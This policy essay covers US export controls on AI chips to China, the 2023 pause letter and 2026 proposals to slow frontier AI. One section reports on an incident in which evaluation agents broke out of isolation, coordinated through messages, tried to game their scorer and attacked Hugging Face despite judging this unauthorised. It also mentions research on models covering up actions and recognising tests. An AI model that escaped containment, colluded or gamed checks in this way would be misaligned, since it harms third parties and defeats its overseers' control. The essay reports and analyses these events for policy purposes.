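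In January, CNAS expected Chinese production in 2026 to equal 390,000 H200s, so the 880,000 H200s approved for import looked like more than twice China's own output. Epoch AI later estimated Huawei's production at more than twice the CNAS figure. By that estimate, the approved chips would have roughly matched Huawei's output for the year, since an H200 has the same processing power as an H100.

The difference is visible in individual data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. In a separate article that November, Epoch AI calculated that this was about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest American site. Single sites are a poor guide to national totals, but training one very large model requires many chips in one place or closely linked.

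### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies also use American chips that the controls were supposed to keep from them. Investigators in Texas broke up a ring that allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. In another case, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle servers worth billions of dollars. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said there was no evidence of smuggling, but on 3 December he told a Senate committee that he believed it was happening, according to The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

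The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities suspect of diverting chips to China. A 2026 Observer article cites reports that Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips since June 2024.

One customer on that scale could make a real difference. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B300 at roughly $40,000, so $4.8 billion would buy 120,000 of them. Each has about 3.4 times the processing power of an H100, so together they would equal about 400,000 H100s, or nearly half of Huawei's output for 2026. That is an upper limit, because many of Megaspeed's purchases were probably older chips and investigators have not established how many went to China.

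According to City Journal, the hardware seized in a single smuggling case is typically worth more than the bureau's annual enforcement budget. James Sanders, one of the two CNAS analysts who wrote about the H200, argues in The Cipher Brief that the controls still work at the current level of smuggling, and that chips able to report their location could make smuggling negligible. Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require some data centres abroad to use a location-reporting tool.

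Chinese companies could not import Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent them over the internet from data centres in Malaysia. This was simpler than smuggling and, until recently, appeared to be legal. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau's guidance had said that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. Chinese companies now lease about 65% of the data centre capacity in Johor, in southern Malaysia. Miller cites estimates that foreign data centres provide a fifth of the AI computing power that Chinese technology companies use, and could have provided a third in 2027. Brookings calls the scale of this evasion "marginal", which is hard to reconcile with a fifth of the total.

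The bureau closed much of this route on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre, wherever it is, will provide companies based in China with more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

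More unusually, the bureau maintains that its October 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* mocks this as a surprise to companies that had relied on how the government enforced the law. Tencent's president said the new rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The new rule is too recent for its effects to show in Chinese models.

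### DeepSeek as a test of the controls

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. DeepSeek's cheap and capable models persuaded many people in January 2025 that the controls had failed, but they showed only that the first version of the rules let through chips good enough to train a strong model, not that a lab could do without such chips. DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint, most recently, by CFR's account, in a December 2025 technical paper.

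Later Chinese models are also an uncertain test of the controls, because some of their developers probably used restricted hardware. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said that the Chinese lab Moonshot most likely trained part of its K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand. The Information reported that DeepSeek had used thousands of chips that had been dismantled abroad and brought into China. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models that suggest training on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell in China. If these reports are right, the strength of the models is evidence of how often developers got around the controls, and much weaker evidence of what Chinese labs could do if the controls held.

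DeepSeek's move to Huawei's chips is a better test. Brookings describes its V4 model as close to the frontier and optimised for Huawei's Ascend line. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for a later version, and it will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei chips. Running a model is easier than training one. It depends heavily on how fast a chip can read from memory, and the best version of the Ascend 950 is comparable to the H100 in memory speed and may match the B300 in memory speed per dollar. Training requires tens of thousands of chips to work together for weeks, which exposes weaknesses in software, and Epoch AI has described the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. A frontier model trained entirely on Huawei chips would be strong evidence that China can work around the controls.

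American models have so far kept a modest but persistent lead over Chinese ones. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models in 2025. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated from its capabilities index that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In June, Brookings still put them months behind. Such comparisons can miss the strongest American models because labs sometimes withhold them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

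### Why a large compute gap produces a small model gap

Huawei produces less than a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, yet Chinese models are only months behind American ones. This is partly because American companies use most of their chips to serve customers and run experiments, and divide the rest among several competing labs. Chinese labs also have chips they bought before the export controls tightened, along with smuggled and rented ones. The gap in size between a single Chinese lab's training run and an American one can therefore be much smaller than the gap in chip production.

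Rapid progress shrinks the gap further when people measure it in months. CFR reports that the computing power of frontier training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. One estimate of progress in algorithms is that they need about a third as much compute each year for the same result. Together these make frontier training about 12.6 times as effective each year (4.2 × 3). If a Chinese lab knows the same methods but has k times less compute, its lag in years is

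lag = ln k / ln 12.6

A follower with a quarter of the leader's compute lags by about six and a half months. With a tenth, the lag is 11 months, and with a twenty-fifth it is only about 15. The calculation assumes that both trends continue and that methods spread immediately. Methods do spread fast, through published papers, open models and people who change jobs. Distillation further reduces the follower's costs.

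Even when one country's best models lag only slightly behind another's, the two countries can still differ greatly in what they can do with AI. RAND argues that the American advantage in total compute will matter for economic transformation even if the best models are equally good. A country with ten times the chips can run ten times as many copies of the same model, whether for customers, armed forces or AI research. The extra copies used for research could widen the gap between models again if AI systems come to do much of the work of improving their successors.

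### Objections

Huang called the controls a "failure" in May 2025 and argued that they would strengthen his Chinese rivals. He had billions of dollars in sales at stake, but independent analysts agree with part of his argument. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) says that depriving China of American chips pushes it to develop its own. Huawei executives have acknowledged that US policy played a role in their turn to domestic technology, according to Tech Policy Press. In September 2026, Huawei said its next AI chip would be ready in early 2027, three quarters sooner than planned.

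Defenders of the controls can argue that Chinese chip production remains tiny beside Nvidia's, and that China might not have stayed dependent on American chips even if Washington had kept selling them. Brookings itself notes that in the early 2000s, long before any chip restrictions, Beijing refused licences to Visa and MasterCard so that a weaker Chinese network could grow. The controls probably made China's effort to build its own chips more urgent, but Beijing had its own reasons to pursue it.

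The American technology think tank ITIF (2025) would keep the restrictions on chipmaking machines but drop the broad bans on chips. Its position is more persuasive than a case against all controls, since Huawei's weakness comes mainly from its lack of machines and memory. But selling the chips would no longer win back the Chinese market, because Beijing has refused most of the H200s, and sales would still give Chinese labs more computing power whenever Beijing let them in.

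A related objection is that the United States gave up leverage. If Chinese companies depended on American chips, Washington could threaten to cut them off in a crisis. The Trump administration reasoned this way when it approved the H200, and some analysts made the same case for letting China rent chips abroad. But this kind of leverage works best before anyone uses it. When Washington banned the H20 and then allowed it again three months later, it showed Beijing the risk of depending on American permission. Brookings now puts the American share of China's AI chip market at zero and sees no prospect of recovery.

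The controls might also make it harder for the American and Chinese governments to cooperate on the dangers of AI. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November 2026 rule, and Beijing could again restrict exports of rare earths, which many industries need. Yet Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. According to China's account, quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, they promised greater cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that their earlier meetings that year had produced an agreement to improve communication on AI risks. The controls have not stopped the two sides from talking, but a promise to communicate is easy to make and doesn't show whether they could agree on limits that either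 would find painful.

Trump has also treated the controls as negotiable. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that he suggested the United States might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years. Congress, by contrast, is moving to tighten the controls. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes bills that would give lawmakers a say in changes to export rules, require chips to report their location, press allies to restrict chipmaking tools, and write controls on remote access into law.

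### Whether the controls have preserved the lead

There is good evidence that the controls limit China's computing power. Chinese chipmakers lack the machines and memory to produce competitive chips in large numbers, and DeepSeek and Tencent, which have no reason to praise American policy, both describe the shortage as a real handicap. The controls have worked best on products that few companies make and that are hard to hide, such as the enormous chipmaking machines that ASML sells in small numbers. They have worked less well on chips. Nvidia sells millions of them through many intermediaries, and the rules on chip sales have changed almost every year.

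The effect on models is harder to establish, because the American lead existed before 2022 and American companies have more money. CFR reports that US cloud companies spend seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, but the Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy the chips. The controls probably account for some of the months by which China trails, but there is no good way to tell how many.

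Amodei's stronger claim, that well-enforced controls are the most important determinant of who has very powerful AI, has not had a fair test, because until November 2026 Chinese companies could rent the chips they were not allowed to buy. The claim will look better if the new rule holds and Chinese labs fall further behind in 2027, and much worse if they keep pace using Huawei's chips.

### Whether anyone has spent the lead on caution

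The argument that a lead gives labs time to be cautious works only if the lead is long enough. Amodei hoped for a year or two, but Epoch AI put the average lead at seven months. By the formula above, a one-year lead would require 12.6 times as much training compute as the follower has, and a two-year lead about 160 times as much, unless American labs also kept their methods secret. Chip controls alone are unlikely to produce a gap that large.

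A lead over China gives safety work more time only if someone can decide to use it that way. Several competing American companies hold that lead, and each is much closer to its American rivals than to DeepSeek. Export controls on China cannot give any of them a clear lead over the others. Anthropic's duty to delay a dangerous model when it has a clear lead, for example, disappears once OpenAI has a comparable model, however far behind the Chinese labs are.

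The U.S. government could make all American AI labs slow down together, and a lead over China would make that less risky. So far it has chosen not to. Trump promised in September 2026 that the government would not limit AI development, and his administration values the lead as a way to win. American labs have sometimes been cautious, most clearly when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. That might have been harder with Chinese rivals close behind, but there is no evidence that export controls affected the decision.

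During the months of lead over rivals, the top labs have weakened their promises to pause and sped up their research. The controls may have preserved the option of slowing down, which would be very useful to a government that wanted to take it.

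## The 2023 call for a six-month pause and the campaigns that followed

Amodei wanted democracies to build a lead in AI and then give up some of it to proceed more cautiously. In March 2023, campaigners had made a simpler proposal, that every leading lab pause at the same time, regardless of which was ahead.

### What the letter asked for

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all labs to pause "for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange one quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Other AI research and the use of existing products could continue.

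Labs and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and outside experts were to check that developers followed them. Any system that met the protocols was to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers and policymakers were to speed up work on new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks, liability rules and public funding for safety research.

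The organisers soon acknowledged that this was a lot to expect from six months. In the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, they wrote that the government measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Their "central hope" was that companies racing each other would stop and work out how to proceed more safely. They suspected that the labs would privately welcome a pause but felt unable to stop alone. They were therefore presenting the pause as a necessary first step and did not claim that six months would make AI safe.

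The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures. The institute's staff wrote it after consulting experts including Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the other signatories saw it only when asked to sign. Some signatories didn't fully agree with it, and pranksters added a few names without permission, so the total is better evidence of public attention than of expert agreement.

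### Demands for a longer halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the letter asked for far too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an article for TIME, he wrote that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years. He called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track every AI chip sold and cap the compute anyone could use for training, lowering the cap over time as algorithms improved.

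Yudkowsky also wanted governments to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, and to accept some risk of nuclear war to stop large training runs. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Another reader replied that neither country had nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky considered a worldwide halt necessary, but even with all these measures he hoped only for a chance of survival.

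The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty for all members of the United Nations. It would ban training any general-purpose system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety could be guaranteed and it would remain under democratic control. The ban would cover any model with more than 10¹² parameters, more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or abilities expected to exceed GPT-4's. An international agency would also have to approve smaller training runs, for example those above 1 billion parameters. Llama 3 8B, a small model, has eight times that many, so the agency would have had to review many training runs.

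The treaty could last indefinitely, since PauseAI accepts that the safety problem may have no solution. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) had proposed a less sweeping treaty, with one compute threshold that nobody could cross and another above which states would regulate development.

### What happened instead

No lab paused. On the letter's first anniversary, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that "if anything" the companies had "sped up". Elon Musk, the most famous signatory, founded xAI the same year he signed.

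The organisers then described their purpose differently. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he was "never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". He said his main goal had been to let people discuss slowing down without being called Luddites. This is hard to reconcile with the letter's demand for an immediate pause, or with the "central hope" in the institute's own FAQ. But the institute had also written in the FAQ that the proposal could help to build political will, so Tegmark did not invent the second aim afterwards.

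By this second standard, the organisers claimed a lot of success. Aguirre's review listed Biden's executive order, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the first AI safety summit in Britain, and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *A pause didn't happen. So what did?* (2024) described an "unbelievable amount of progress and momentum". Outside the campaign, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) also credited the letter with making it normal to express deep fears about AI, and judged that the organisers had lost the fight for a pause but might be winning a longer one.

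The claim is weakest for the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021. The institute's FAQ listed the law among the measures the institute already supported. The summit and the executive order followed the letter, but they also followed ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had given millions of people their own reasons to worry. Tegmark himself said the letter had released "pent up anxiety". The letter probably brought the debate forward and made it more respectable, though nobody can separate its effect from that of the products.

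The summits also moved away from what the campaigners wanted. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler et al., 2026) reports that the meetings have grown in scale and participation, but they have not produced the treaty PauseAI wanted. The campaigners' effects are easier to trace on smaller matters. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group's British branch worked on a letter in which members of parliament pressed Google DeepMind to keep its safety commitments. The company had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, but a couple of months after the letter, it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The timing suggests that the pressure helped, but Google may have planned to give access anyway.

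The letter may also have cost the campaigners some allies. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, accused its authors of "virtue signaling" and told Axios that they had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

### What would anyone do with the time?

The objection that has lasted best is that a pause in 2023 would have wasted the time it gained. *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), by the AI researcher Nora Belrose, makes the technical case. It argues that safety researchers learn by trying methods on real models and correcting what goes wrong, and that a pause would have left them with nothing stronger than GPT-4 to work with. Belrose compared this to the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose models to experiment on and, in her view, produced theories that mostly turned out to be useless or misleading.

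Amodei reached a similar verdict in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He argues for slower progress now but says that a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. In his view, studying them to solve the alignment problems of later systems would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He considers today's models an almost endless source of insight and believes that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

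He is largely right about the experiments. Researchers have learned things from the cover-ups in Mythos Preview, and from the models that silently recognised tests, that they could not have learned from GPT-4. The campaigners' FAQ mentioned one early exception, documented by OpenAI, in which GPT-4, when prompted, tricked a human worker into solving a test meant to keep out bots. But that episode was very different from the behaviour that researchers study now.

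The campaigners' better answer is that experiments were only part of the plan. Audits, liability rules and a system for tracking chips take years to set up, and work on them can begin before a dangerous model exists. Amodei's own first step in 2026 is to put outside evaluators inside the labs, and he also wants more time for public deliberation. Both would have been useful in 2023. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of frontier labs in July, warns that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow progress deliberately. An earlier start might have produced some of those tools.

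Campaigners also distrust any promise to stop later. Aguirre wrote that drivers should not wait to brake until their front wheels are over the cliff. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a 2026 essay, calls the "maybe pause later" position incoherent because its supporters never explain what they would do if they concluded that only a global pause could work. The essay also argues that milder proposals have already "wasted 3 years". Four leading companies have weakened their own pledges to pause, which gives this distrust some support.

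A pause can be designed to avoid the objection. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* distinguishes a simple pause from a "surgical" one, which gives more weight to researchers' need for advanced models, and a "regulatory" one, which includes a plan for political preparation. The 2023 letter had the beginnings of a regulatory plan, but its timing depended on the release of GPT-4 rather than on how much researchers could learn from the models they had.

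### Catching up afterwards

Chips and ideas would keep accumulating during a pause on training. Belrose cites a trend in which graphics-chip performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years. After a ten-year pause, or four doublings, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power. Developers could then jump to much stronger models, with little chance to find and fix problems on the way. She thinks such jumps account for almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI.

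The effect depends heavily on the length of the pause. In six months, the same trend improves chips by only about 15%. Algorithmic progress matters more. If it halves the compute needed for a given result every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated, six months of research cuts that compute by about 40%. When the pause ended, the two trends together would let a lab train with about 1.9 times as much effective compute for the same money. A lab that had also kept buying chips could go further, and might soon catch up to where it would have been without a pause. The world would have gained six months without stronger models, followed by a larger step than usual.

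Advocates of longer halts have tried to deal with this. Yudkowsky's falling compute cap is one answer, and PauseAI suggests limits on publishing new training methods and on improving hardware. Those limits would affect far more people than the few labs the 2023 letter targeted. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* instead argues that stored-up computing power matters little compared with the acceleration that will come when AI systems take over AI research. But automated researchers need chips too, so a stockpile would add to that acceleration.

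### Who would stop, and who could check

According to Astral Codex Ten's essay, the companies most worried about safety are also the most likely to obey a pause, so a pause that can't be enforced on everyone else mainly holds back the careful ones. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, feared in *We're not ready* that a law with too many loopholes would have the same result. It would work as an "honor system", in which people worried about the risks left the field and the rest raced ahead.

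The 2023 letter answered part of this by calling for all key actors to take part and for governments to step in if they refused. The institute's FAQ added that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That now looks doubtful for a pause limited to American labs. Epoch AI later estimated that China had lagged the United States by an average of seven months since 2023, so a six-month pause could have erased most of the American lead, although Chinese labs that learn from American models would also have slowed down. Tegmark thought people overstated the problem, arguing that the Chinese Communist Party fears losing control to a company's AI and already regulates its technology firms strictly.

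The AI policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, thinks a purely American pause is the most likely kind. In his view, politicians worried about jobs and data centres would pass a domestic moratorium and put off an international treaty, and the chips, money and talent would move abroad. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* predicts that the US national security establishment would resist a pause that binds only America, and that the president would veto it or negotiate an international one. Leicht replied that this requires an establishment strong enough to delay a pause but not to kill it. His argument is stronger, because the plan relies on opponents of a pause for its hardest part, making the pause international.

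An international pause would need a way to detect violations. The letter called for a verifiable pause without describing how to verify it, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute GPT-4 had used. Tegmark told Albergotti that few companies make the chips and that large data centres are visible from space. PauseAI also proposes inspections, energy monitoring, rewards for whistleblowers and chips that report their location. These methods can find a large data centre but are less able to show what it is being used for. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presents a treaty based on MIRI's research and acknowledges that it is difficult to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

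A pause gets harder to verify the longer it lasts. PauseAI itself expects that training a potentially superintelligent model may one day take only a few thousand dollars of computing, perhaps on consumer hardware. The six-month pause was therefore the easiest version to police, but also the least useful. A halt of 30 years would give researchers far more time, but it would require control over much more of the world's computing. Belrose fears that a global authority with such powers could become a permanent tyranny.

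### From a pause to a prohibition

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the institute defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement asked for more than the 2023 letter but applied to systems that did not yet exist. It also put the burden of proof on developers, because the ban would last not for a fixed six months but until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably.

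The signatories included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former adviser Susan Rice. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the Duke and Duchess of Sussex also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. More than 134,000 people have now signed, over four times as many as signed the 2023 letter.

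The institute also published a poll of Americans, which Hardin describes in the launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. It found 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the current unregulated course. In the same announcement, Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes everyone who did not choose the status quo, including anyone who was unsure. The fair figure for support of the statement's central demand is 64%, which is still a clear majority.

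Signatories also disagreed about what they had signed. Russell described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. The text doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't specify who decides when scientists have reached a consensus or when work on ordinary models becomes work on superintelligence. This vagueness probably helped such different people agree, but it also means a lab could train its next model without clearly violating the proposal.

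### Judging a measure that nobody tried

Nobody adopted the pause, so its effects remain unknown, but the labs' refusal counts against it as a practical plan. "Pause Giant AI Experiments" made the participation of every key actor a condition, and none took part. Opponents' forecasts that a pause would lead to sudden jumps in capability and drive researchers abroad are also untested.

The open letter proposed that labs and experts use the pause to write shared, independently audited safety protocols. More than three and a half years later, the companies in the White House Accord are still working on common standards, so six months would almost certainly have been too short. Campaigners can answer that the work went slowly because the labs never stopped competing, and events since 2023 don't rule that out.

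Some of the people who could have paused then have since changed their minds about slowing down. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei's call in September 2026, and that Musk, now running a rival lab, wrote "Dario is right." They endorsed a slower pace for models much more capable than GPT-4, after the Hugging Face break-in. Their support makes a slowdown more feasible than it was in 2023, but is weak evidence that stopping at GPT-4 would have made anyone safer.

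## Proposals to slow AI development in 2026

Campaigners outside the labs wrote the 2023 pause letter. In 2026, the heads of the leading labs and more than a thousand of their employees began calling for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, but not halting it, so that safety work can keep up.

### AI systems that build AI

Anthropic raised the idea of slowing AI development on 4 June in *When AI Builds Itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors while people do less and less of the work. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Warning*, and the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025.

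Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much progress, and Anthropic said that people still drove the development of its models. But a lab that automated most of its research might improve its models faster than anyone could check them. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the company's conclusion that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Anthropic did not offer to slow down alone. It wrote that a meaningful slowdown would need well-funded labs in several countries to agree. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* treats that condition as a reason the race can't slow down.

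### The Hugging Face incident

That July, OpenAI was using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym to test how well several models could hack. The models ran as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they found a way to leave messages for one another, got online and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

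The agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages were among them. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, but carried on.

METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board to help one another cheat between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had found a way to get the answers within hours, but believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. Their most common reason for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some agents ended their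 own runs to gather information for the rest. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they were worried about.

The investigators rarely found agents whose goal seemed to be deceiving people. The agents were trying to get a good score, which is less alarming than a plan against their developer, but 700 of them still attacked a company unrelated to their task. METR and Redwood did not examine OpenAI's safeguards because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover them.

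OpenAI's account shows how those safeguards failed. One of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and going online in late May, but the people leading a security response on 5 July did not know how serious this was. They rebuilt the damaged system, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were communicating again. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its models until 20 July. In November, California sued OpenAI over the incident, alleging that it had failed to contain its experimental systems. OpenAI disputes this, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*.

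The model behind most of the attack was for internal research, and OpenAI never intended to release it. A policy that applies only before release would therefore not have covered it. Altman wrote in September that the labs' older safety frameworks had focused on deploying finished models and paid too little attention to development, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

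### From a request to a plan

The July statement *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by AI company employees, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement has since grown to 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, commented that going slower would help but that nobody was willing to stop alone.

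On 12 September, Amodei called outright for a slowdown. His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown what misaligned agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

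His plan had three steps. First, labs would admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic has since done. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, those countries' governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, quickly backed him. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, backed him on the condition that a handful of organisations could not control the mechanism, as Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026) reports. Agreeing with a rival's essay requires very little, and some of the endorsers had other interests. For example, Anthropic rents data centre capacity from Musk, as International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports.

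Governments were much less welcoming. Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. Ten days after the essay, Trump told the United Nations that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". A week later he signed the White House Accord. Its outside audits resemble Amodei's first step, but it sets no limit on the speed of AI development.

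### The November proposals

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. The fullest summary is Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

1. Companies must assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as when they release it. They must also disclose serious incidents.
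2. A government agency, or an outside body that it approves, tests the models and audits the companies. Officials can block a model's training, internal use or release if it poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators get nearly the same access as employees.
4. After a large gain in capability, a company must wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one. The agency can extend the wait.
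5. A model that reaches a given level of capability must meet safety and security standards for that level. If it doesn't, officials can stop its training or deployment.

In June, Amodei had proposed letting the government block releases. The new plan would also let the government intervene in training and internal use, where the Hugging Face incident began. States could pass stricter laws, and companies that obeyed the federal law could still be sued for negligence.

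The waiting period is the most original part. A 60-day wait would allow at most six generations of models a year to each help build the next, even if training took no time, and a 90-day wait would allow at most four. While labs still need months to build each model, the rule would affect them fairly little, especially since older models could go on helping with research. It would matter much more if automation cut the time between generations to weeks.

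Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied the same day with the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They repeated Pachocki's proposal to set capability limits, based on perplexity and other tests, that labs could cross only with adequate safeguards.

Altman and Brockman also want an evolving limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people might not be able to control something they are far from understanding. This differs from Amodei's waiting period, which limits how quickly models improve one another. A lab that made one enormous leap each year could obey the waiting period and still break OpenAI's limit. OpenAI's proposal is also vaguer. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* points out that Altman and Brockman, unlike Amodei, don't say who should enforce the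 limits.

Without a law, the companies would have to agree on limits among themselves, which may be illegal. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, so Amodei wants the government to grant an exemption. According to a Wired report cited by Infobae, OpenAI had asked lawmakers whether a coordinated pause would break the law. Altman argued that companies could start without an exemption by improving their own safeguards. He is right, but this doesn't solve the problem Amodei was addressing, that a company slowing down alone may fall behind its competitors.

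### Pacing, a pause and a ban

Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think pacing is far too weak. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, unveiled on 23 September, combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban.

| | Amodei's pacing plan | 2023 pause letter | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would stop | Use of a much stronger new model to improve the next one, and any model that fails its safety standard | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced AI development |
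| For how long | 60–90 days after each large gain, or until the model meets the standard | At least six months | Permanently for superintelligence, and until new rules are in place for the rest |
| Who would enforce it | A government agency | The labs, or governments if the labs refused | A new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence |

The bill introduced by Sanders and Casar would require federal approval before advanced AI systems are deployed. People who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* adds that the bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements so that nobody else builds superintelligence either.

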